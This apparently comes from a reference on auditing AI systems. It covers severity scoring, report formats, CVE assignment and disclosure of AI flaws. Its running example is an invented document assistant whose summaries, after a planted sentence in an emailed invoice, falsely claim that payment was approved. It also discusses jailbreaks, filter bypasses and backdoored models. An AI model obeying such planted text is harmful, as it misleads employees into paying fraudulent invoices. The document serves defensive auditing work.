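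The planted invoice attack has a working demonstration, and an attacker could send invoices automatically. Each success might gain only one payment, the attacker gets limited control over the assistant, and there is little danger to the public. Mansour Bahar and Wazan give the rating "scheduled" to a jailbreak with the same answers, so the supplier would repair the invoice flaw in a planned release. If the assistant could release payments itself, some of the answers would change, and so might the decision.

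SSVC is gaining official support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CISA's directive BOD 26-04 replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with SSVC for US federal agencies. The CVE Program recommends adding SSVC analysis to vulnerability records where practical, and the AIVSS team is developing an SSVC companion to its scores.

A supplier can dispute a decision tree's rating more easily than a formula's, by pointing to a particular answer. But a tree may not separate AI findings any better. In the 2024 study, 26 of the 32 jailbreak, prompt injection and poisoning attacks were rated "immediate". The raters had only descriptions of the attacks, not a particular customer's system, so they couldn't tailor the ratings to a specific stakeholder, as SSVC is designed to allow. The tree also has no question about success rates, so the auditor would have to consider those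 separately.

Security teams often combine severity scores with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE identifier, so it has no estimate for the planted invoice.

### Proposals for rating jailbreaks

In mid-2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for techniques that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to develop it. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government had briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak, so disagreement about a jailbreak's severity could have large consequences.

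An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the calculation underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it, so the calculated level is a real minimum, unlike the floor in AIVSS. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the assessor stops at the first question and records CJS-0.

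One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging library. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would rate CJS-0. An assessor who uses this scale therefore has to date the ratings and list the tools they compared the model with.

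Anthropic's scale partly accounts for success rates, because a jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores higher than one that needs many attempts. Resilient Cyber objects that the scale leaves out which systems the model can access. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to live servers than in a customer service chatbot. AIVSS factors in the agent's tools but not how often the attack works.

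Resilient Cyber also argues that companies shouldn't control the scale used to judge their own models, and suggests AIVSS as the most natural place for the work. The article's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. The point about independence is still good, but it isn't evidence that AIVSS has the better formula.

The CJS scale would be of little use to an auditor of the invented assistant. The planted invoice lets an attacker commit fraud but gives them no new hacking ability, and Anthropic leaves fraud out of the classifiers that the scale accompanies. The scale would suit an audit of a general-purpose model whose supplier claims the model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

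### What would show that a scale works

A useful scale should give similar results when different people rate the same finding. Even CVSS, with its long specification, doesn't always do this. NVD publishes comparisons of two assessments of the same flaw, and the two for CVE-2024-45744 agreed on only five of eight values. At the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, the person who reports a flaw, the project team and the security team often score it separately and then discuss their differences. Rating AI findings also requires choices that CVSS assessors don't face, such as whether a document store counts as memory. OWASP gives only one set of ratings for each of its ten examples, so the examples can't show whether another assessor would have chosen the same ratings.

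A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading if a scale uses only a few bands. Suppose two auditors rate findings at random, but each uses the bands in the same proportions as OWASP's AIVSS examples, with 70% Critical and 30% High. They would agree 58% of the time by luck. With the proportions from the CVSS column, they would agree 28% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

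kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the auditors agreed on 80% of findings, kappa would be 0.52 with the AIVSS proportions and 0.72 with the CVSS proportions, where 1 is perfect agreement. A study of AIVSS should therefore report kappa as well as the percentage agreement.

Auditors can also agree on scores when the scale measures the wrong thing. Researchers could test for this by giving auditors pairs of findings that differ in one respect, such as whether an attack succeeds 1% or 60% of the time, and checking whether the more dangerous finding scores higher. AIVSS would fail on that pair because it would give both findings the same score.

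The hardest test of severity scores is whether high scores predict real damage. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Researchers could run the same comparison for AI packages by recording the scores during each audit and later checking which findings attackers had exploited. They would need many audits with comparable records, including findings that suppliers rated Low and never repaired.

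## Recording findings in a machine-readable report

Researchers would need comparable records to test a severity scale, and the same records would help a supplier track its repairs. Several published formats cover parts of an audit, but none has standard fields for the main facts of a behavioural test, such as how many trials the auditor ran.

### What belongs in fields and what belongs in prose

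Suppose the auditor repeats the planted-invoice test on version 2.5.0 of the invented document assistant. If both reports are PDFs, somebody has to find the two results and check whether the attack, settings and judge were the same. If the reports store these facts in fixed fields, a program can match the tests and report that the attack succeeded in 12 of 200 trials on the earlier version and 5 of 200 on version 2.5.0. The program can also note that chance might explain the difference, or reject the comparison if the auditor changed the judge.

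Software can also check a report for contradictions. OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), a draft from a standards consortium, includes mandatory tests for security advisories. An advisory fails if it gives one product contradictory statuses or if a CVSS score doesn't match the values used to calculate it. Such tests can't detect a false entry that is consistent with the rest of the report, such as 200 trials recorded by an auditor who ran only 20.

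Fixed identifiers help people trace a repair to the requirement behind it. In NIST's example of election systems, the requirements for security, hardware and accessibility can be in separate documents, which makes it hard to see which test supports which requirement. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language OSCAL* claims that automation can cut audits from months to minutes. That may be true when the evidence already exists as data, but it wouldn't shorten the 200 trials or the time a person needs to read the summaries.

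Moving results between tools can lose information. DefectDojo, a tool for tracking findings, imports results from promptfoo, which runs hostile prompts against a model. According to DefectDojo's *Promptfoo (LLM eval & red-teaming)*, the import merges successful attacks of the same type on the same model into one finding and records their number. It ignores the attack text when looking for duplicates because promptfoo varies the text between runs, which would otherwise make the same weakness look new after every scan.

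DefectDojo doesn't record failed attacks as findings, so 12 successes in 200 attempts could look the same as 12 in 12. It also skips tests that crashed, so a scan in which every test crashed would produce no findings, just like a scan in which every attack failed.

Some of the report has to stay in prose. The auditor must explain how a false summary might lead an employee to pay an invoice, what the root cause is, and where the supplier disagrees. The success criterion also has to be written out, for example as "states or clearly implies approval". A program can store that wording, but it can't reliably tell whether another auditor's wording means the same thing.

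If a report's prose and its machine-readable fields conflict, readers need to know which to believe. OASIS's rule for its own specifications is that separate machine-readable files prevail over the text. An audit could adopt this rule for numbers, since a test program can write them into the fields directly from its logs.

### SARIF for tool results

Tools that inspect code can report their findings in SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. Developers often run several of these tools, and OASIS created SARIF so that developers can combine and compare the results. The current standard is version 2.1.0, published in March 2020 and corrected in August 2023.

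A SARIF file describes one or more runs of a tool. Each run lists results, and the main fields of a result are the rule the code broke, a message, a severity level and a location. The static analysis warning about the invented assistant's model loader fits this format well. The rule is about unsafe deserialization, the location is the line that loads the file, and a developer's editor can open that line directly.

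The finding about the planted invoice has no obvious location. The auditor could cite the line of Python that passes the invoice's text to the model, but that line works as intended. The invoice isn't part of the package, and the model file has no lines to cite.

Choosing the line of Python as the location could also hide results. GitHub's *About SARIF output* explains that CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, gives each result a single location and by default merges results that have the same message and location. If an AI testing tool did the same after trying 20 differently worded invoices, two successful attacks could appear as one result because all 20 invoices pass through the same line of code. A developer might then protect the assistant against only one of the two attacks.

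The auditor can put the number of trials in a property bag, which is SARIF's place for extra data. The file would still be valid, but a program written for code analysis would probably ignore the number.

SARIF may become more suitable. According to Keaton's *Request a Special Majority Vote to approve a clarified charter for SARIF* (2025), the committee considers the format useful for analysis in general, and it approved the clarified charter that June. The first word of the name will change from "Static" to "System" in version 3.0, according to OASIS's *Opportunity to join and support the SARIF TC for version 3.0* (2025). Version 2.2 has to come first, and in OASIS's *No meeting today, sorry* (2025) a member was still asking what that version needed. Auditors can use SARIF for the code now rather than wait for version 3.0.

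### OSCAL for plans and results

OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a family of NIST formats for documents ranging from catalogues of requirements to assessment results and repair plans. NIST's *OSCAL v1.2.1 Reference* describes the formats, and the OSCAL Foundation has reference pages for version 1.2.2. OSCAL includes a format for mapping one catalogue to another, which could connect an AISVS requirement to the nearest control in SP 800-53.

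NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* describes the format for results, which NIST based on the assessment report that FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, uses. It comes closer than the other formats to covering a whole audit:

| OSCAL field | Entry for the planted invoice |
|---|---|
| Import of the assessment plan | A link to the plan, which identifies the assistant |
| Reviewed controls | The requirement that an uploaded document must not make a summary claim a false approval |
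| Assessment subject | Version 2.4.1 in the reference installation |
| Assessment log | When the trials started and finished |
| Observation | The judge flagged 12 of 200 summaries, with the evidence attached |
| Risk | An employee may pay an invoice that nobody approved |
| Finding | The assistant doesn't meet the requirement |

An observation can be evidence that a system meets a requirement or fails to meet it, so the auditor can record passes as carefully as failures. The file can also list false positives, recommended repairs and a date when the results expire.

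The figures of 12 and 200 have no fields of their own and would normally go in the observation's description. NIST's *OSCAL 1.0.0 Release Candidate 2* removed the option of adding arbitrary fields but still let authors link to outside files. Authors can also attach named properties, and NIST's *Complete v1.0.1 XML Metaschema Reference* shows that some property names can be locally defined. One auditor might therefore record "trials" and another "runs", and a program comparing their reports wouldn't match the two.

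A bigger obstacle for small suppliers is that every OSCAL results file needs an OSCAL assessment plan, which draws on a security plan for the system. A federal agency that runs the assistant probably has a security plan already. The supplier ships a package that many customers install in different ways, so the auditor would first have to write a security plan for the reference installation. OSCAL therefore suits audits of one customer's installation, especially in the US government, but it is a lot of work for a single release of a small package.

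### CSAF and VEX for notices to customers

A supplier uses the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) to tell customers about vulnerabilities in its products. OASIS (2025) announced that version 2.0 had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153. The second draft of version 2.1 dates from February 2026. A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document is a type of CSAF document that states whether a vulnerability affects a product, and why.

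An advisory consists mainly of a list of products and a list of vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability can have identifiers, weakness types, scores, a status for each product, and remedies. OASIS lets suppliers identify a product by a file's hash, so the invented supplier could tie an advisory to one exact set of weights.

The planted invoice finding is easy to record at first. It has no CVE number, but a VEX document can use an identifier from another system, such as the auditor's own finding number. The document lists version 2.4.1 as "known affected", and the supplier adds advice for customers.

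The difficulty comes when the supplier retrains the model and wants to call version 2.5.0 "not affected". The standard has five machine-readable reasons for that status:

- The vulnerable component isn't in the product.
- The component is there, but the vulnerable code isn't.
- The vulnerable code never runs.
- An attacker can't control the vulnerable code.
- Built-in protections prevent an attacker from using the flaw.

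Four of these reasons are about components and code. The supplier could give one of them for a version of the assistant without the summary feature, but not for a retrained model, which still reads the same invoices with the same code. The remaining reason is built-in protections, but the supplier would have to show that they *prevent* the attack, and even 200 failed attempts don't show that. The supplier may write its own explanation instead, but customers' programs can't process it automatically.

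The remedy categories are more useful. Customers can assume that a "vendor fix" fully resolves a vulnerability unless the advisory says otherwise, whereas a "mitigation" only reduces the risk. Retraining should therefore count as a mitigation, and version 2.5.0 should keep the status "known affected". For the false tickets, an approval step in the ticket tool's code could reasonably count as a vendor fix.

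The second draft of CSAF 2.1 adds a place for metrics that the standard doesn't yet support, where a supplier could put an AIVSS score or the number of trials. Version 2.0 doesn't have this. Neither version has a natural place for requirements the package passed or tests the auditor skipped, so a CSAF advisory can follow an audit but can't replace the audit report.

### in-toto attestations for signed statements

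A buyer who receives an audit file has to check who issued it and which software it describes. The open-source project in-toto publishes an attestation format that supports both checks. Its *Statement layer specification*, version 1.0, defines the part that connects a claim to a file. This part has four fields: the format version, the subject, the type of claim, and the claim itself, which in-toto calls the predicate. An outer layer holds the signature.

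The subject is one or more files, each with its hash. Software matches the subject by hash alone, so nobody can pass off an audit of one model file as an audit of another by renaming the file. For a hosted model, the name and version would have to go in the predicate instead.

This matching can go wrong if the auditor chooses the wrong subject. For example, if the auditor lists only the main model, a customer could keep that model but replace the system prompt. The hash would still match, and the customer's software would accept an audit of a differently configured assistant.

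The maintainers of in-toto have approved predicates for common uses. Xygeni, a company that sells supply chain security software, describes one for vulnerability scans, which records the scanner, the vulnerabilities it found and their severity. Another, for test results, has fields for the overall result, the configuration, lists of tests that passed, failed or gave a warning, and a web address for more information.

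In-toto's test result predicate records the planted invoice attack only as a name in the list of failed tests. It does not show whether the attack worked once in 200 trials or every time. But in-toto allows custom predicates, so an auditor can add the missing fields and keep the signature and hash matching.

### The AIVSS report schema

Version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS includes a schema for audit reports, which is a set of rules that lets software check whether a file has the right fields and permitted values. Of the formats discussed here, the AIVSS format is the only one designed specifically for AI findings, but it mainly records how an assessor calculated a score.

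| Information | Treatment in the schema |
|---|---|
| System name, date and assessor | Required |
| System version | Optional |
| Finding's identifier and risk category | Required |
| Finding's title and description | Optional |
| CVSS score and its vector string | Required |
| Ten agent factors, threat multiplier, mitigation factor and final score | Required |
| File hashes and model settings | No field |
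| Trials and success rate | No field |
| Evidence and remedy | No field |

A valid report on the invented assistant could therefore omit the version number, and buyers would not know whether it covers 2.4.1 or a release from last year. Each finding could also consist of only an identifier, a category and a set of numbers, with no description of what the attacker did.

The category must be one of OWASP's ten risks for AI agents. The planted invoice fits "Agent Goal & Instruction Manipulation", but the path traversal flaw in the upload service has no suitable category because it doesn't involve an agent. The auditor would have to mislabel it or leave it out. Four of the ten names have "&" in the schema but "and" in the document's text, so an auditor who copies one from the text produces an invalid file.

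The schema checks each number separately and doesn't add up the ten factors or apply the formula, so validation can't ensure that the scores are "calculated consistently", as OWASP states it does. The planted invoice should score 7.6, but a report that gave it 1.0 with the same factors would still pass validation. The schema also accepts any mitigation factor from 0.67 to 1, although the scoring rules define only three values. CSAF's test for CVSS scores shows that a program can check the arithmetic, and OWASP could publish a similar test for AIVSS.

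The schema allows extra fields, so an auditor can add trials, evidence and a remedy without making the file invalid. But a misspelt optional field also counts as an extra one. If the auditor typed `sytem_version`, the file would pass validation and a buyer's program would find no version.

### A combined record

The combined record described here is this reference's own proposal. No standards body has reviewed it, and no existing tool supports it. It uses published formats for the parts they handle well and adds fields for the rest.

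| Part of the audit | Format |
|---|---|
| Component list | SPDX or CycloneDX |
| Tool warnings about code | SARIF |
| Result for each requirement | OSCAL if the customer already uses it, otherwise a plain list |
| Behavioural tests | New fields |
| Signature and link to the package | in-toto statement |
| Later notices to customers | CSAF, including VEX |
| Reasoning, root causes and disagreements | Prose report |

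The subject of the in-toto statement is the component list, which already contains the hashes of the model, the code and the settings. A buyer's program first hashes the installed files and compares the hashes with those in the list, then hashes the list itself and looks for a signed audit with that hash. A changed system prompt fails the first check. Because every customer has different documents, the auditor should mark the document store in the list as part of the test environment, so that the program doesn't require it to match.

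The predicate contains the hashes of the SARIF file and the prose report, along with a record of each finding. To fill in the record for the planted invoice, suppose a person has now read the 12 summaries that the judge flagged and confirmed that 8 of them contain the false approval:

```json
{
  "finding": "F-07",
  "title": "Planted sentence makes a summary claim payment approval",
  "artefacts": {
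    "component_list": "sha256:92ab…",
    "main_model": "sha256:b7c9…"
  },
  "settings": {
    "file": "sha256:a915…",
    "temperature": 0.7,
    "filters": "on",
    "session": "new for each trial"
  },
  "requirement": {
    "list": "local",
    "id": "LOCAL-04",
    "pass_if": "no confirmed success in 200 trials",
    "result": "fail"
  },
  "attacker": {
    "controls": "one emailed invoice",
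    "needs_account": false,
    "adapts_attack": false
  },
  "attack_inputs": {
    "count": 1,
    "file": "sha256:6e10…",
    "access": "restricted"
  },
  "success_criterion": "Summary states or clearly implies that finance approved the payment",
  "trials": {
    "planned": 200,
    "completed": 200,
    "errors": 0,
    "flagged": 12,
    "confirmed": 8
  },
  "judge": {
    "model": "second language model, version 3.2",
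    "known_failures": { "labelled": 200, "flagged": 4 },
    "known_successes": { "labelled": 100, "flagged": 90 }
  },
  "severity": {
    "cvss_vector": "CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N",
    "cvss_score": 5.3,
    "aivss_score": 7.6,
    "mitigation_factor": 1.0
  },
  "weakness": "CWE-1427",
  "remedy": "Show payment status from the finance system in a field the model can't change",
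  "not_tested": [
    "other wordings",
    "adaptive attacks",
    "longer conversations",
    "other languages",
    "recognition of the test"
  ],
  "expires": {
    "if_changed": ["application", "main_model", "settings"],
    "after_months": 12
  }
}
```

**Trials.** The record contains counts instead of a success rate because a program can calculate the rate and its confidence interval from the counts but can't recover the counts from "6%". Separate entries for flagged and confirmed successes show how much the result depends on the judge. A person who reads only the flagged summaries will miss any successes that the judge missed, so 8 is a minimum. Crashed trials also have their own entry.

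**Requirement.** The auditor wrote LOCAL-04, so its full wording belongs in the prose report. Without it, a second auditor can't compare results on that requirement. The auditor also chose the pass condition, and a buyer who considers 200 trials too few can see the condition and ask for more trials.

The **weakness** field can hold a type such as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which DefectDojo assigns to prompt injection findings. Because the field is optional and the record has no fixed list of categories, the record can describe the path traversal flaw as easily as the planted invoice. For the path traversal flaw, the auditor would leave out the judge and record one trial.

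The list of tests not performed must not be empty. Auditors can only record the omissions they notice, so a program should start the list by copying every test in the agreed plan that has no result. The auditor then adds any tests that should have been in the plan but weren't.

OSCAL can store an expiry date, but a new model file can make the result out of date the day after the audit. The record therefore also lists the components whose replacement would invalidate the result.

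Software should reject a record if the completed trials and errors don't add up to the planned number, if there are more confirmed successes than flagged ones, or if a score doesn't match the value calculated from its inputs. These checks would be quick to write and would catch some mistakes that a schema can't.

A buyer can then apply its own rules. If its build system rejects any package with an unresolved finding of 7.0 or more, the rule has to name the scale, because the invented assistant would be accepted under CVSS and rejected under AIVSS. A company that pays many invoices might prefer to ignore both scores and reject any package in which an attacker without an account succeeded even once.

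### Box-ticking and leaked attacks

Critics of fixed forms argue that people fill them in without thinking. Gekker and colleagues raised this concern about weak audit protocols, and the placeholder descriptions in public component lists support it. A form also focuses attention on the items it lists. Korczynski and Korczynski found their most instructive flaw by asking who supplied the uploaded files, a question that no list of fields would have prompted.

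The proposed record reduces this risk mainly by including facts that others can check. An auditor can write "robust against injection" without running a test, but a claim of 200 trials should come with 200 saved outputs. A buyer or second auditor can ask for ten at random and repeat those trials. Forms can also require fewer fields for simple findings, so that auditors aren't tempted to fill space with standard phrases.

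An auditor can fill in every field honestly and still report a pass based on weak attacks, such as one clumsy sentence run 200 times. The entry `adapts_attack: false` is a warning sign, but only a person who reads the attack can judge how good it was. The prose report should therefore explain why the auditor chose these attacks, and the buyer should have someone competent read that explanation before relying on the numbers.

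Publishing the exact attack would let an attacker copy the planted sentence and email it to every company that uses the assistant. The sentence might work on other products built on the same general model, whose suppliers know nothing about the audit. The audited supplier could also misuse it by training the model to resist only that wording before the retest.

If a report omits the attack, the supplier can't reproduce the finding, and a second auditor can't tell whether the first one used a serious attack. Keeping the attack secret forever also gives limited protection, because a capable attacker can develop a similar one.

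To deal with this, the auditor keeps the attack in a separate file and publishes only the file's hash in the record. The supplier gets the file, while buyers can see that the attack exists, what it achieved and how often it worked. If the auditor releases the file later, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the one from the test. An attacker could work out a one-sentence attack by hashing likely sentences until one matched, so the auditor should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

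The auditor also needs to mark who may see each file. CSAF uses the Traffic Light Protocol labels, which run from CLEAR for public documents to RED for named recipients only. It can also restrict a document to a listed group. OASIS suggests CLEAR as the default because most advisories are public. That default would be dangerous for a file of working attacks, so the auditor should choose the label deliberately.

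Because access is restricted, most readers have to trust the auditor about the attack. A reasonable compromise is to let a second auditor see the file under a confidentiality agreement and add a signed statement that the attack works as described. For the retest, the auditor should withhold some wordings from the supplier and publish their hashes in the first report to show that they existed before the repair.

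## Assigning identifiers and disclosing vulnerabilities

An audit report goes to the people who commissioned it, but other customers may be running the same flawed version of the package. A CVE number gives those customers, their scanners and the supplier a common name for the flaw. Flaws in the code around a model routinely get CVE numbers, but people still disagree about whether a flaw in the model itself should have one.

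### How a finding becomes a CVE record

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can issue a CVE number. There are more than 530 CNAs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), including software suppliers, open-source foundations, researchers and national response teams. Each has a stated scope, often its own products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation that supervises CNAs decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the supervisor must direct another CNA to assign the identifier.

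Under these rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The term also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. The flaw doesn't need to have a fix, but the CNA must expect it to become public.

Because of this last condition, the path traversal flaw gets no number if the supplier of the invented document assistant repairs it quietly under a confidentiality agreement. Customers on the old version also get no warning. The audit contract should therefore specify which findings the supplier will publish, and when.

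The record must include at least one affected product, the type of weakness, a description and a public reference. It should also give the fixed versions. For the path traversal flaw, the entry might be "all versions before 2.4.2", which a scanner can compare with the installed version. Hosted services have no installed version, so a record can use dates instead. Under the program's older *CVE Counting Rules*, flaws that existed only in an online service didn't get numbers.

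The current rules would treat the invented findings differently:

| Invented finding | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal in the upload service | A number | Ordinary flaw in the product's code |
| Unrestricted loading of pickle files | A number for the application | The application accepts files that can run code |
| Ticket tool writes without approval by default | Probably a number | CNAs should count insecure default settings, but may exempt well-documented ones |
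| A reworded instruction gets past an injection filter | Probably no number | Getting past an inherently imperfect detector doesn't normally count |
| A backdoor in the general model, if someone found one | The CNA's choice | CNAs may count products that somebody has modified to be malicious |
| Planted invoice produces a false summary | Disputed | The fault may lie with the application, the model or both |

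### CWE-1427 in a real record

A record also classifies the weakness. For prompt injection, the usual type is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, in the Common Weakness Enumeration. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's instructions.

CVE-2026-123498, published on 8 November 2026, concerns veans, a part of the task manager Vikunja that supplies project information to a coding agent.

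| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issued by | VulnCheck |
| Affected versions | All before 2.7.1 |
| Attacker | A project member with write access |
| Weakness | CWE-1427: veans copies project titles and task content word for word into the agent's trusted instructions |
| Possible result | The agent changes the developer's copy of the code or runs commands |

The flaw fits the CVE system well because it is in the code that assembles the prompt. The developers could change that code, and users can install version 2.7.1. But the description omits which models follow the planted text and how often, so it does little to help users who can't update yet judge the danger.

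The planted invoice is harder to classify. According to the Common Weakness Enumeration, another type may fit better when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted, which can happen in indirect prompt injection. A record for the coding tool DeepSeek-Reasonix lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. An auditor could list both for the invoice.

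A record from 25 November describes a flaw that depends on the model. Amazon's hosted coding service Kiro Web, when used with "specific models", could run an attacker's commands if the agent repeated crafted content back to the user. The record lists five examples of these models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, but only in its prose description, so searching the product field for GLM-5 won't find it. The dates also conflict, because the description gives "before 2026-10-30" while the version field includes that day.

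Classification errors make the records hard to count. The CWE-1427 page links to 32 records, but one of them describes an ordinary flaw in how the IBM i operating system calls a library and doesn't mention a language model.

### Whether a model should have its own number

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVEs proposed for models describe faults in the software around them. For example, the framework that loads a pickle file is at fault when the file runs code, and a service is at fault when it lets an attacker send enough queries to copy its model. NVIDIA compares such attacks to SQL injection, in which the database works as designed but the application passes it unchecked text.

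NVIDIA also considers whether an identifier would help users find and fix a flaw in one particular model. An identifier recording that a model can be jailbroken would not help, because all models can be.

The SQL comparison is imperfect because an application developer can fully separate commands from data in a database query, but not in a language model's input. The Kiro Web record also suggests that models differ enough for users to benefit from knowing which ones are affected.

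The security vendor Zafran argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that vulnerabilities need identifiers because defenders find it harder to write detection rules or set repair deadlines if every researcher describes the same data-poisoning method differently. The argument is plausible, though it is about convenience rather than evidence of harm. If the invented assistant's general model turned out to have a backdoor, customers could search their component lists for one number.

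The two sides are closer on poisoning than on prompt injection. NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve a CVE, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track. It still thinks checking where data and models come from is often the better tool.

The CVE rules don't neatly handle backdoors that fine-tuned models can inherit from their parent. Products that share vulnerable code must share a CVE number, but a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that isn't sure whether they share it should issue separate numbers. Because fine-tuning alters the weights that carry the backdoor, one backdoor could end up with dozens of numbers, which would defeat Zafran's purpose.

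Another rule nearly settles the question for prompt injection. If a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, the CNA has to consider whether there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there is, the CNA assigns each vulnerable product its own identifier; otherwise, it assigns one identifier to cover them all.

The supplier can make the ticket tool secure by requiring approval, so the identifier belongs to the application. There may be no fully secure way to have a model summarise strangers' documents, and a single identifier for that problem would cover a huge range of products without giving their users anything specific to fix. NVIDIA's approach seems right for most prompt injection findings, but a backdoored model should have an identifier.

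### The draft playbook and OpenAI's policy

The CVE AI Working Group, formed in August 2024, has tried to clarify which AI flaws should get CVE identifiers. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) from 1 October 2025 describe the group's draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI. The draft covers problems such as prompt injection and unsafe model loading, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than models. Board members wanted the draft to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

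No final version seems to have followed. The rules that took effect in August 2026 mention AI only where they prohibit CNAs from deciding whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology.

Meanwhile, developers set their own policies. OpenAI (2025) is a CNA for its own products and published its policy in November 2025:

| Reported problem | OpenAI's treatment |
|---|---|
| Important, exploitable flaw in software it distributes | Generally gets a number |
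| Flaw on its own servers | Generally doesn't |
| Jailbreak, hallucination or policy bypass | Outside the policy, with separate reporting channels |
| Misconfiguration, extra hardening or informational finding | No number |

OpenAI's policy makes sense if identifiers are meant to alert customers to updates they need to install. But an auditor who tested a hosted model in January would also want to know that the provider fixed a serious flaw in March, because the January results may no longer apply. Amazon issued an identifier for a flaw in Kiro Web even though customers had nothing to install.

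OpenAI doesn't always make the final decision on whether a flaw on its own servers gets a CVE number. If the flaw is public and a CNA has announced in advance that it won't issue a number, the CVE Program requires the supervising organisation to make its own decision. But a researcher would still have to show that a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the program's definition, which is disputed.

### Disclosure without a patch

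In conventional coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and keeps quiet for a limited period, often a few months, while the supplier writes a patch. The patch's release is a natural date for both sides to publish, and customers know what to install.

Retraining a model doesn't provide such a clear date. If retraining only makes the planted invoice work less often, the invented supplier could say it has dealt with the problem, or ask for secrecy until the attack's success rate reaches zero, which may never happen. OpenAI asks finders to wait for "a solution or sufficient mitigation", but finders and OpenAI could disagree about what is sufficient.

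An audit contract can avoid this argument by setting a publication date, such as 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. On that date the auditor could publish the type of attack, how many times it succeeded before and after retraining, and any restrictions that customers can apply themselves. The exact wording of the attack could stay in the restricted file.

CVE records handle partial repairs as poorly as VEX statements do. The CVE rules let a CNA treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, but assigning a new CVE ID each time the supplier retrained the model would mostly cause confusion.

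Flaws that affect several suppliers are harder to disclose, because the suppliers will need different amounts of time to respond. If one publishes early, it exposes the others' customers. The auditor may also be unable to identify every supplier, because many companies don't say which model their product uses.

Confidentiality terms can also stop a researcher from warning other suppliers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticises Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because participants can't disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets researchers report the same technique to other developers, and publish it at an agreed time.

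Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw some of their evidence from personal experience. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers. Neither is therefore a neutral observer, but readers can check the programme terms they quote.

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach to jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about the work required, other developers could still use the warning that disclosure provides.

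### The proposed AI flaw report

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) pointed out that efforts to hold AI developers accountable rely heavily on periodic audits and lack a structured way to report problems that users find later. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, present a standard report for this purpose, which they developed with 32 co-authors. An entry for the planted invoice could be:

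| Information in the flaw report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Document assistant 2.4.1, with the main model's hash |
| Timestamps | When the auditor ran the trials |
| Description and how to reproduce it | A planted sentence makes a summary claim approval; the attack file is available on request |
| Policy the flaw violates | An uploaded document must not cause a false claim of approval |
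| Tags to help set priorities | Prompt injection; possible payment fraud |
| How often it happens | 12 of 200 summaries flagged, 8 confirmed |

The last row is the main improvement on a CVE record. Longpre and Appel recommend statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, so a developer can see whether retraining has helped. The report also covers biased answers, harmful advice and other flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities.

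Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) calls a flaw "transferable" if it is likely to appear in similar systems. Appel explains that this can happen when systems have similar training data or architectures. Under the proposed framework, the finder sends one report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which forwards it to everyone who may need to act, including model developers, hosting services and application developers, and sets a delay before the public sees it.

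Under the proposal, the centre would have to find every affected supplier instead of the hypothetical auditor. Component lists could help if they recorded each model's lineage in a form that software can search. The centre would also hold many working attacks, so it would need strong security.

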